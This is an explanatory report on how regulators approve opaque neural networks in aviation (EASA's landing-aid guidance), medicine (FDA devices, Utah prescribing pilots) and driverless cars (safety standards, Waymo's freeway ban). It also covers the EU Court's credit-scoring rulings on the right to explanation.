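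Engineers often draw software development as a V, with requirements running down one side and verification up the other. EASA and Daedalean drew it as a W because developers verify a neural network twice. They test the trained model, then test it again after moving it to the aircraft's computer.

### Authority and possible harm

EASA (2024) describes its scheme in the second issue of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The paper is not binding, but companies can use it to prepare for approval. It classifies AI applications by how much authority the system has:

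| Level | Division of authority | EASA's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | AI supplies information; a person decides and acts | Runway guidance on a cockpit display |
| 1B | AI suggests an option; a person decides and acts | Suggesting a radio frequency mentioned by air traffic control |
| 2A | AI carries out tasks assigned in advance; a person oversees it and can override it | Boeing's experimental taxiing system |
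| 2B | AI and a person share a goal and can redistribute tasks as they go | Proxima, an imagined AI team-mate for pilots |
| 3A | AI decides and acts; a person monitors it remotely | – |
| 3B | AI decides and acts with no person involved | – |

These levels do not measure danger. A landing aid that only displays guidance is Level 1A, but a pilot who trusts wrong guidance could hit the ground short of the runway. EASA assumes the aid could contribute to "hazardous" failures, one grade below catastrophic.

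As with ordinary aircraft software, the harm a failure could cause determines the development assurance level, with A the most demanding. EASA will initially limit networks trained on labelled data to Level C or below, and models trained without labels to Level D. It has too little operating experience with them to allow higher levels, and nobody has yet found accepted ways to meet some of the objectives at Levels A and B. Developers can sometimes assign a lower level to ordinary items that have independent backups, but they may not do so for items within the machine learning constituent.

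On an airliner, a hazardous failure condition normally requires Level B, which would put the landing aid over EASA's limit. The requirements for small private aircraft are less strict, so a product like this has a better chance of being certified for them.

EASA groups the evidence into four building blocks. Trustworthiness analysis comes first and is always required in full. The developer describes the application and its users, then assesses safety, information security and ethics. AI assurance covers learning assurance, explanations for engineers and investigators, and in-flight data recording. Human factors covers explanations for pilots and how people and AI share tasks. Safety risk mitigation adds protection if the other evidence leaves too much risk. EASA included this block because it may not always be possible to "open the 'AI black box'" far enough to meet every objective.

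### Defining the conditions and collecting the data

Daedalean's landing system is for private aircraft approaching hard-surface runways in daylight and good visibility. Ordinary software prepares the image from a forward-facing camera, and a convolutional network finds the runway and its four corners. Ordinary software then calculates the aircraft's position, smooths the results over successive frames, and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct descent path.

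The developer first defines the conditions for the whole system, including altitude, descent angle, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. The network's operational design domain adds brightness and contrast, because these affect the image directly. The permitted range for one condition can depend on another. On a standard 3° descent, an aircraft is about 52 metres up at 1 kilometre from the runway and 157 metres up at 3 kilometres. If the developer specified the altitude and distance ranges separately, the domain would include steep approaches that nobody flies.

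Omitting a condition, such as worn runway markings, is more dangerous than choosing a bad range for one, because the dataset will still seem complete. The joint study therefore supplements a review of the listed conditions with software that detects images unlike the collected data. This software can reveal a gap only if it is given an image from outside the dataset.

Even with a complete list of conditions, there are too many combinations to cover evenly. Dividing each of the eight conditions into five ranges gives 5⁸, or 390,625 combinations. Some are impossible and many are similar, so the developer must justify which ones to sample. *EASA's Artificial Intelligence* describes MLEAP, a two-year research project by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis, which looked for practical ways to meet the learning assurance objectives. Its subjects included whether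 a dataset is complete and representative.

People mark the four corners of the runway in every image. Several people label and check the data independently, reviewers inspect samples using a statistical standard for quality control, and the developer compares the labels with other sources. These checks should reveal most random errors but might miss a shared misunderstanding. If everyone marked the start of the tarmac instead of the painted landing threshold, the test labels would contain the same mistake, and the network could pass by reproducing it.

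The developer divides the images into three sets for training, comparing models during development, and final testing. Splitting the frames at random would put nearly identical images from one landing into all three sets. Daedalean therefore took runways and landings into account, so that the test would include runways the network had never seen. An independent group created the test set, and nobody labelled it until the test phase, which prevented developers from tuning the network to it.

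### Training and evidence of generalisation

Developers document the network's design, the loss function, the random starting weights and the computers they used. They then retrain the network on different samples of the data to see whether the results remain similar. This can reveal that a network depends heavily on a few images. But anything missing from the full dataset is also missing from every sample.

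EASA also wants "quantifiable generalisation bounds", meaning numerical limits on how much worse the network could perform on new data. The runway example combines limits based on testing with limits based on the complexity of the model. A simple version of the first kind applies when the network fails on a share p̂ of n independent test images. With probability at least 1 − δ, its true failure rate on images of that kind is at most

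p̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For 3,000 images and δ = 5%, the margin is 2.2 percentage points. This is looser than the limit for a test with no failures, but it applies to any number of failures.

A complexity-based limit uses the training images, so it must allow for the possibility that the network has merely memorised them. If the weights take up k bits, a simple version has a margin of

√((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

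A network with a million 32-bit weights has k = 32 million. Even with a million independent training images, the margin is about 333 percentage points, which is useless because a failure rate cannot exceed 100%. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take more than a billion images. Tighter formulas exist, but for a network this large, the separate test set is likely to provide most of the useful evidence.

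How failure is measured also matters. Suppose the landing system reports a runway in 100 frames and is right in 98, but misses the runway in 12 other frames. Its precision, the share of reports that are correct, is 98%, but its recall, the share of runways it finds, is only 89%. Missing a runway leaves the pilot without guidance for a moment, while a false report could direct the aircraft to a road.

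Small errors in locating the runway's corners can cause large errors in the calculated position. Suppose a runway appears 40 pixels wide from 1 kilometre away. Its apparent width is inversely proportional to distance, so an error of one pixel shifts the estimated distance by about 2.5%, or 25 metres. From 3 kilometres, the runway is only about 13 pixels wide, and the same error shifts the estimate by about 225 metres. The FAA's study analyses how such errors affect the calculated position.

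The ordinary software that smooths the network's results helps with errors that vary from frame to frame. It helps much less if low sun affects the whole approach, because consecutive frames will then be wrong in the same way. The requirements for the network therefore cover both errors in single images and the distribution of errors over sequences of frames.

### Moving the network into the aircraft and monitoring it

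The aircraft's computer may use different hardware and software from the training computers, and developers may round the model's weights to save memory. EASA expects developers to identify every such change and check that it does not harm the model. In the 2021 study, EASA and Daedalean recommended doing most of the verification on the final version of the model as it runs on the aircraft's computer. Developers then need much less evidence that the training software worked correctly.

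Because time was short, the flight tests used commercial graphics processors without aviation certification instead of following this approach. The results therefore cannot show how the network would behave on production hardware.

In flight, the system estimates its uncertainty and checks for images unlike its training data. If either check fails, it switches off its guidance. Developers can also compare its output with satellite navigation or a radio landing aid. A network may still give a wrong output with low estimated uncertainty when an image resembles the training data, and the radio comparison works only at airfields that have the equipment.

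EASA considers that this example could meet all the objectives for trustworthiness, learning assurance and explainability without extra risk mitigation. That conclusion is optimistic because the studies did not include complete system requirements, which EASA acknowledges would be central to a real assessment. EASA used its examples to judge whether the objectives were practical and did not intend every example to meet all of them.

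Approval under the guidance applies to a frozen network, which must not continue learning in service. Later changes require the developer to repeat the affected work. For example, installing the camera on another type of aircraft could change the range of views, so the developer would have to revisit the data and the model tests. Moving the network to a new onboard computer mainly requires repeating the implementation tests.

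### What explainability means in aviation

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an application produces its results. The level of detail and the timing should suit the person receiving the information.

Explanations should help developers, certification staff and accident investigators understand how inputs lead to outputs, find remaining bias, and show that the network has no unintended behaviour. Some methods describe the network as a whole, for instance by finding images that strongly activate particular units, while others describe a single output. The FAA's study used saliency maps to see which parts of an image mattered most, since a network might rely on nearby objects or on markings found at only one airport.

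Saliency maps can reveal possible problems to test further, but they are weak evidence that a network is sound, because some kinds of map failed Adebayo and colleagues' checks. EASA calls the methods in its guidance illustrative and expects research to improve them.

Accident investigators also need a record of the system's inputs and outputs. EASA suggests that when storage is limited, the system could record only its outputs, or only moments when its confidence was low or its output conflicted with another sensor's. The second option could omit the case investigators most need, in which the network gave a wrong output with high confidence and no other sensor revealed the error.

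The landing aid shows pilots a magnified picture of the runway with the detected corners marked, along with the system's uncertainty. If the corners are in the right place, the guidance should be accurate, so a pilot can check the result at a glance. EASA calls this a powerful explanation, though it shows only how well the network has done and doesn't explain how it found the corners. This check works only when the pilot can recognise the right answer, which is one reason it suits a landing aid in good visibility, since a pilot in cloud would have nothing to compare the corners with.

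A network can therefore meet EASA's objectives even if no one can follow its internal computation. EASA acknowledges that learning assurance may not make a network's inner design sufficiently transparent. Besides testing the network, developers must identify who needs explanations, choose methods that meet those needs, and provide a measure of confidence in the output. Explanations do not replace the tests, because EASA regards explainability as impractical unless learning assurance provides confidence that the system performs as intended.

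### Rules and standards in 2026

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They contain general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and cover systems that assist people or work with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses by September.

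The proposal follows from the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft, but Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation law so that future aviation rules must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. EASA presents its proposal as a response to those requirements. Aircraft makers would then address them through aviation certification, without needing a separate assessment under the Act.

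A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, such as aircraft design or air traffic control. The trade news service Unmanned Airspace reported in its coverage of the first proposal that EASA planned the second for 2026, but it had still not appeared in September. Until EASA connects the general specifications to the rules for each area, an applicant cannot know exactly how those specifications will affect a particular product.

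EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposal adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. Including Level 3 does not mean that EASA is ready to approve aircraft that fly without human involvement. According to Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the Spanish flight school FTE Jerez, EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and expects Level 3B approvals in 2050. Mitchell made these remarks in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on the 2025 proposal.

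The accompanying industry standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, has also taken longer than planned. SAE members submitted about 1,800 comments in a ballot that ended in April 2025. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's WG-114 web page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Worked examples and other supporting documents are due in mid-2027.

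The first issue will cover uses only up to Level C, and only networks that learn from labelled data and stop learning before they enter service. It leaves information security and human factors to other documents. These limits closely match EASA's initial policy, so publication would give developers an agreed process for the less critical uses but not for Levels A and B.

The draft also shows that correctness has to mean something quite different for a neural network than for conventional software. SAE International & EUROCAE say that a deployed model is software and is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified", but they also equate safety in machine learning with performance at agreed thresholds and acceptance of some error. If a conventional program misses one runway in a thousand, engineers treat the failure as a bug to fix, whereas a network with the same record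 may satisfy its requirement, provided that the rest of the aircraft can tolerate the misses.

### Objections and EASA's replies

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, says that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical aviation if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It also warns against giving AI even limited operational authority, and wants AI to meet the same standards as any other system. Read strictly, these demands would exclude all deep networks and all Level 2 systems.

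In the same Halldale article, EASA points to its limits on how critical an AI system may be, its ban on learning in service, and its requirements for explanations and continuous monitoring. It says operators must understand a system's limitations and be able to intervene safely. EASA's framework addresses the concern about accidents better than the demand for understanding, because it reduces the harm an opaque network can cause without making the network transparent.

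Specialists in dependable computing raise a related objection. Conventional assurance makes up for the limits of testing with a thorough understanding of the design, and nobody understands a deep network that well. They would therefore trust the network as little as possible and rely on conventional components to keep the system safe. In the landing example, ordinary software could reject any guidance that would take the aircraft below a safe height.

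EASA largely concedes this point for Levels A and B in its current limits. The disagreement will matter more if manufacturers ask for higher levels, for example to connect the landing system to an autopilot. EASA notes that such a connection would give the system more authority and could make a failure more severe. Evidence that is adequate for a display the pilot can ignore may not be enough for a system connected to the autopilot.

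The opposite objection is that certification considers the accidents a system might cause but gives no credit for those it prevents. The unsigned essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) describes a response in Proposed Issue 03, under which EASA could lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. An EASA board would judge each case, and the reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failure conditions.

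This could help a landing aid that prevents many more accidents than it causes. But an applicant would need good evidence of the benefit before the system had flown widely, and pilots might become less careful once they had the aid. According to the essay, EASA would allow systems to collect data in "shadow operations". Such trials could measure how often the network is right, but not how pilots would behave when relying on it.

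### What the authorities have approved

Companies can apply for approval without waiting for the new rules. EASA considers its general safety requirements for aircraft systems still valid for AI. For the first projects, its 2024 guidance anticipates special conditions, which are additional requirements that an authority writes for a product with unusual features. These conditions make approval possible, but each applicant has to negotiate much of the evidence individually.

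The FAA deals with new technology project by project. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the agency favours introducing AI gradually, starting with less critical uses, and relying on existing aviation rules and industry standards where possible. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. The roadmap does not specify which tests would be enough for a network to be accepted.

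*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American report on research from 2021 to 2024, says it is still uncertain how to certify these systems with confidence. ED-324/ARP6983 could eventually give both authorities a common basis for certification, since staff from aviation authorities and companies have contributed to it.

In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) described AI assistance for aircrew as an application still being explored, and did not name any learned component certified for a safety function. EASA's guidance includes Daedalean's landing system and Boeing's taxiing system as worked examples, not as approved products. At an EASA conference the same month, the finalists in a competition for AI projects included FOR-DEC AI, which helps crews organise information and compare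 options. Its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, says the pilot still makes the decisions.

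## Approving opaque systems in medicine and on the road, 2018–2026

American regulators have let opaque networks diagnose patients since 2018, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several US cities. In both fields, approval has depended far more on measured performance than on whether anyone can follow the computation, though the quality of the measurements varies widely.

### A trial with 900 patients

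Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Screening prevents most of this blindness, but specialists are scarce and many patients never see one. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which analyses photographs of the retina taken in an ordinary clinic and reports whether the patient needs a specialist. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, it was the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any branch of medicine. No physician reads the images before the patient gets the result, and the manufacturer, unusually, accepts liability by contract.

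IDx-DR uses neural networks to look for particular signs of disease, such as small haemorrhages, and another algorithm combines their outputs. This makes it less opaque than a single network trained to diagnose directly from a photograph. But the main evidence for its authorisation was a trial that measured how often the system was right.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports a trial of 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics, none with a history of retinopathy. Operators who had completed a standard training course ran the AI. Certified photographers also took wider, stereoscopic photographs and cross-sectional scans, which a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded. The AI had to detect more than mild disease, meaning that at least one eye had either retinopathy at level 35 or above on an established severity scale or diabetic swelling at the centre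 of the retina.

| Measure | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of patients with the disease whom the AI flagged | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity: share of patients without it whom the AI cleared | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |
| Imageability: share of patients with usable images | – | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% |

The researchers fixed the targets in advance, based the reference diagnosis on better images than the AI had, and ran the trial in the kind of clinic that would use the product. The weakest result was the sensitivity of 87.2%, which beat the target, but its confidence interval extends below 85%, so the true figure may be below that. The AI missed about 25 of the 198 patients with the disease.

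A patient who gets a positive result will want to know how likely she is to have the disease, which also depends on how common it is. If a share p of patients have it, the probability for a flagged patient is

0.872p / (0.872p + 0.093(1 − p)).

In the trial, 23.8% of patients had the disease, as did 75% of those the AI referred. In a clinic where only 10% of patients have the disease, the share of referred patients who have it would fall to 51%, so about half the referrals would be false alarms. The share of cleared patients who have the disease would also fall, from 4.2% to 1.5%. A clinic can calculate these figures without knowing how the networks work.

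The trial measured accuracy and not whether fewer people went blind. That depends on whether flagged patients go to the specialist and get treatment.

### The evidence behind 1,614 devices

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, reached the market through the FDA's De Novo route, as *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* notes. This route is for devices with no predecessor. Most AI devices go through 510(k) clearance, an easier route in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,195 510(k) clearances among 1,247 AI devices, or 96%. The FDA can still ask for performance data, but a maker rarely has to run a trial like the one for IDx-DR.

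The FDA's list had 1,614 entries by September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). None used generative AI. The FDA (2026) had asked for public comments on generative AI the month before. The total is only a rough guide to the number of approved deep networks because the list goes back to 1995 and includes older kinds of machine learning, and the FDA cautions that it is not comprehensive.

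Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and medical literature for evidence on the devices cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start of a study. Twelve had posted results, and three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or hospital readmission. Most of the studies were observational, and many had small, homogeneous groups of patients.

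These figures probably understate the evidence, since makers also submit unpublished test results to the FDA, and a search can miss trials that don't name the product. A trial of patient outcomes would be excessive for software that only sharpens a scan. But a hospital choosing a product cannot weigh unpublished results, and it needs to know whether the software will be as accurate with its own scanners and patients.

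In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of non-binding principles. Under the principles, makers should tell users what a device is for, where it fits into clinical work, how well it performs, what data it was developed on, and its known limitations and biases. They should also describe the logic behind the device's output when that is available. A maker that cannot explain its network's logic can therefore still follow the principles if it discloses the rest.

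Updates raise another problem, because a retrained network is no longer the one the FDA reviewed. Since 2022, US law has let a maker submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, sets out the protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release the changes it covers without a new application.

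Suppose the maker of a retinal system wants it to work with a second camera. The plan might require images from 500 new patients, a sensitivity of at least 85% and no loss of accuracy in any ethnic group. The maker releases the retrained network if it passes and otherwise keeps the old version in use. Detecting a different disease would fall outside the plan. The arrangement works only if the test remains independent, because a maker that checked every update against the same 500 patients and kept whichever version scored best would gradually fit the network to the test.

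### When reliability is enough

The philosopher Alex John London defended this reliance on performance in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also adopted treatments because a plausible theory supported them, and trials later showed that the treatments did no good. London argues that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, verifying that a method works can matter more than explaining why.

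Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that a model trained on hospital records had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have killed some asthmatic patients. The researchers found the error because they could read the rules of an interpretable model, and they worried that a neural network trained on the same records had learned it too. This well-known case seems to count against London's position. London would restrict each system to the task for which someone has validated it, and predicting deaths under existing care is a different task from choosing the care. His answer is sound, but somebody has to notice that the tasks differ, and a readable model helps with that.

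In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reach a similar position by arguing that the explanations are weak. They discuss a heat map for a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The map highlights cloudy lung tissue, which would justify the diagnosis, but also the edge of the heart and perhaps texture left by the X-ray machine. A doctor is likely to assume that the network relied on the same feature she would have. Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that explanations of single decisions offer clinicians false reassurance, and that thorough validation on varied patients is a better safeguard. They still see a use for explanations in examining a model as a whole.

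Both arguments imply a demanding standard for opaque systems. Drugs whose mechanism is unknown are approved on the basis of trials on patients, but Lunde found outcome evaluations for only three of 1,357 devices. A network may also lose accuracy when a clinic buys a new camera, whereas a drug's chemistry is the same in every hospital. London's reasoning supports IDx-DR much better than it supports a device cleared mainly by comparison with an older one.

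Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), gives a reason for explanations that does not depend on accuracy. Institutions such as employers, courts and welfare offices hold power over people who cannot easily leave them. To look after their interests, these people need to know how the rules produced a decision and why the institution thinks those rules are justified. They can then plan ahead, correct mistakes and hold officials to account. Vredenburgh calls this informed self-advocacy.

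A patient screened for retinal disease has little need for an explanation of the network. She and the clinic both want an accurate result, and if she doubts it, a specialist can examine her eye, which settles the question better than an explanation would. A borrower who is refused a loan has no such check, because nobody will ever find out whether she would have repaid it, so she can defend herself only by disputing the lender's reasons.

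Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that a commercial algorithm used to choose patients for extra care predicted their future costs. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But less money was spent on Black patients with the same illnesses, so they were sicker at any given score, and fewer of them qualified. Testing the cost predictions would not have revealed this injustice. A patient left out of the programme needed to know that the hospital was using cost as a stand-in for need, which it could explain without examining the model's inner workings.

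### Prescribing under diminishing supervision

Utah is collecting evidence on medical AI while patients are already using it. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of creams and other topical products. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of supervision. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review the AI's decisions after they are made, up to the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample from then on.

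The pilot amounts to approval by supervised use, although it is not a certification. Under its 2026 agreement with the company (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*), Utah relaxes certain rules for 12 months but expressly does not endorse or approve the technology.

In a parallel pilot, the company Legion's AI can renew prescriptions on its own only after physicians have agreed with it in more than 98% of the first 250 cases, which they review before renewal, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. The Utah Department of Commerce also requires the system to hand a patient over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks.

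Legion could pass the first stage with four disagreements in 250 cases, which would show with 95% confidence that the true disagreement rate is below about 3.6%. Nine disagreements in the next 1,000 would lower that limit to about 1.6%. These are reasonable checks on common errors but not on rare ones. If Nolla's system harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no harm among the first 500. That uncertainty is tolerable for acne cream but would be much less so for blood thinners.

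Agreement with a physician is also an imperfect measure of correctness. Bansal and colleagues found that people tend to accept an AI's advice whether it is right or wrong, so a physician who sees the proposed prescription first may agree with it too readily. Asking some physicians to prescribe before seeing the AI's choice would give a better test.

An earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic automates prescription renewals, led to open conflict. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending it immediately. The board complained that nobody had consulted it and warned that patients who renew without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy*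 (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen objected to the staged design, arguing that it makes human review episodic instead of continuous. Utah approved three more pilots in October, all of which could eventually operate without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026).

The state has since drafted a law that would clarify the distinctions. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises its three classes. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system acts under an approved written protocol, and a provider reviews the action later. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. The draft defines meaningful review as a provider's evaluation of the specific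 output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. By that definition, checking a weekly sample is not meaningful review for the patients outside the sample. The draft is for the 2027 legislative session, and the state is still inviting comments.

### Safety standards for learned parts of a car

Carmakers rely mainly on three international documents to argue that a car's electronics and software are safe. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. Engineers score each hazard for severity (1 to 3), how often the car is in the relevant situation (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm (1 to 3). The standard assigns grades from a table that is equivalent to adding up the scores. A total of 10 gives grade D, the most demanding; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A.

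A fault that could block the command to brake in city traffic scores 3 for severity and 4 for exposure. If an attentive driver could usually brake in time, the third score might be 2, for a total of 9 and grade C. In a driverless car, the third score would be 3 and the grade would rise to D. At the higher grades, developers trace requirements to code and measure test coverage, much as they do in aviation, and trained networks cause the same difficulties.

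A network can also be dangerous without malfunctioning, as when it overlooks a child in a costume even if every calculation is correct. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards, which come from the limits of a design. Developers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual costume, and classify driving scenarios as hazardous or not and as known or unknown. They reduce the known hazards by improving the system or restricting where it drives. They search for unknown ones in simulation and on the road, then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

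ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification (PAS) from 2024, adapts both standards to AI. A PAS needs less international agreement than a full standard. Developers turn the car's safety requirements into requirements for the learned component, justify their choice of data, analyse how the model could fail, and monitor it in service. They assemble the results into an assurance argument, a form of safety case. Explanations can support the argument, but developers do not have to show that a person can follow the network's computation.

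### Who approves a driverless service

These standards are voluntary in the United States, where carmakers certify their own compliance with federal vehicle rules. No federal agency approves driving software before it goes on the road, though the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration oversees recalls. In the EU, an authority must approve an automated driving system before sale, under vehicle law that the AI Act leaves in place.

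States decide where driverless cars may operate, and in California a company needs two approvals. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for testing and commercial deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission (2026) decides whether the company may charge passengers, and in August it approved a filing by Waymo, Google's sister company. Regulators can also withdraw permission. Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car subsidiary, lost its permits for deployment and for testing without a driver, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

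The California DMV tightened its autonomous vehicle rules in April 2026. Under the rules, described in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying for deployment. It must drive cars for 50,000 miles in each testing phase and submit a structured safety case. Police can issue notices for traffic violations, and the department can limit a fleet's size and speed, as well as where and in what weather it operates.

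Meeting the mileage requirement is weak evidence of safety. Human drivers in a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had 4.06 crashes per million miles, or about 0.2 crashes per 50,000 miles. A car with several times the human crash rate could easily finish a phase without a crash. Evidence of safety therefore has to come mostly from the safety case before deployment, and from the road record afterwards.

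### Waymo's record and the closed lanes

Waymo has the largest such record. The company calculates that, over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, also reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

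The insurance institute's study supports the general conclusion but found a smaller reduction in crashes. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco.

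On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Three had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the DMV's complaint of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". Waymo replied that the incidents at the construction site had caused no collisions or injuries, and also paused its driverless freeway service in other states.

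Similar incidents in May had led Waymo to pause freeway trips for the first time, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars because they could drive past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The company made corrections and gradually resumed freeway trips from late July. According to recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), its cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. The new recall covered all 4,488 cars, which Waymo kept off freeways as an interim remedy. A second recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

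The crash record and the ban do not contradict each other. The incidents involved no collisions, so they don't appear in the injury statistics at all, even though a car among road workers is plainly dangerous. Even if some had ended in crashes, the average might barely have moved. Suppose human drivers crash at the same rate everywhere, while a driverless fleet has 82% fewer crashes on most roads but 20 times as many on the 0.1% of its miles that pass roadworks. Relative to the human rate, the fleet's overall rate is

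0.999 × 0.18 + 0.001 × 20 = 0.20,

which is still 80% fewer crashes. The people who work on those roads would bear most of the risk, while passengers and other drivers enjoyed the benefit.

The record also covers too few miles to compare death rates precisely. At the national rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 270 million miles. Waymo did not open freeway trips to passengers in California until November 2025, so much of the mileage probably comes from ordinary streets. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from older miles.

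Understanding the network would help Waymo's engineers find out why a car drove past the cones, since their first correction evidently did not address the whole cause. Road workers have no use for such an explanation, unlike people who are refused credit. California will lift the restrictions when the company shows that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo could meet that condition with tests at many different closures, including layouts that its engineers did not use when they developed the fix. More miles on ordinary streets would do little to meet it.

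## Courts and lawmakers decide what must be explained, 2023–2026

When the GDPR took effect in 2018, it was unclear whether a lender had to tell a refused borrower the reasons for her refusal. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) addressed the question in two credit cases, in 2023 and 2025, and mostly sided with the borrower. Meanwhile, lawmakers have created another right to explanation in the EU's AI Act, postponed most of the related duties, and started to revise the GDPR article that the Court had just interpreted.

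### When a credit score is itself a decision

A German lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information from the credit bureau SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, the bureau told OQ her score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

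The same argument had succeeded in Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2014, and it left applicants with nobody to ask for an explanation. The bureau knew how it had calculated the score but, by its own account, made no decision, so it did not have to disclose the logic of one. The lender made the decision but generally did not know how the bureau had calculated the score.

According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this case was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. They concluded that a score significantly affects people because the German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. A score is therefore an automated decision in its own right if the lender "draws strongly"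 on it.

The CJEU did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a credit score for the scoring itself to count as an automated decision. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores surely meets the test. If it refuses 60 after looking at their salaries and savings, it can reasonably argue that the score did not determine the outcome. The credit bureau's legal duties therefore depend on how lenders use its scores, which it may not know.

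The judges also held that Article 22's prohibition applies whether or not a person invokes it, which settled a question Brkan had raised. A credit bureau whose scores count as decisions therefore needs to fall under one of the article's exceptions, such as authorisation by national law. The German court that referred the case seriously doubted that Germany's scoring law qualified, because the law regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

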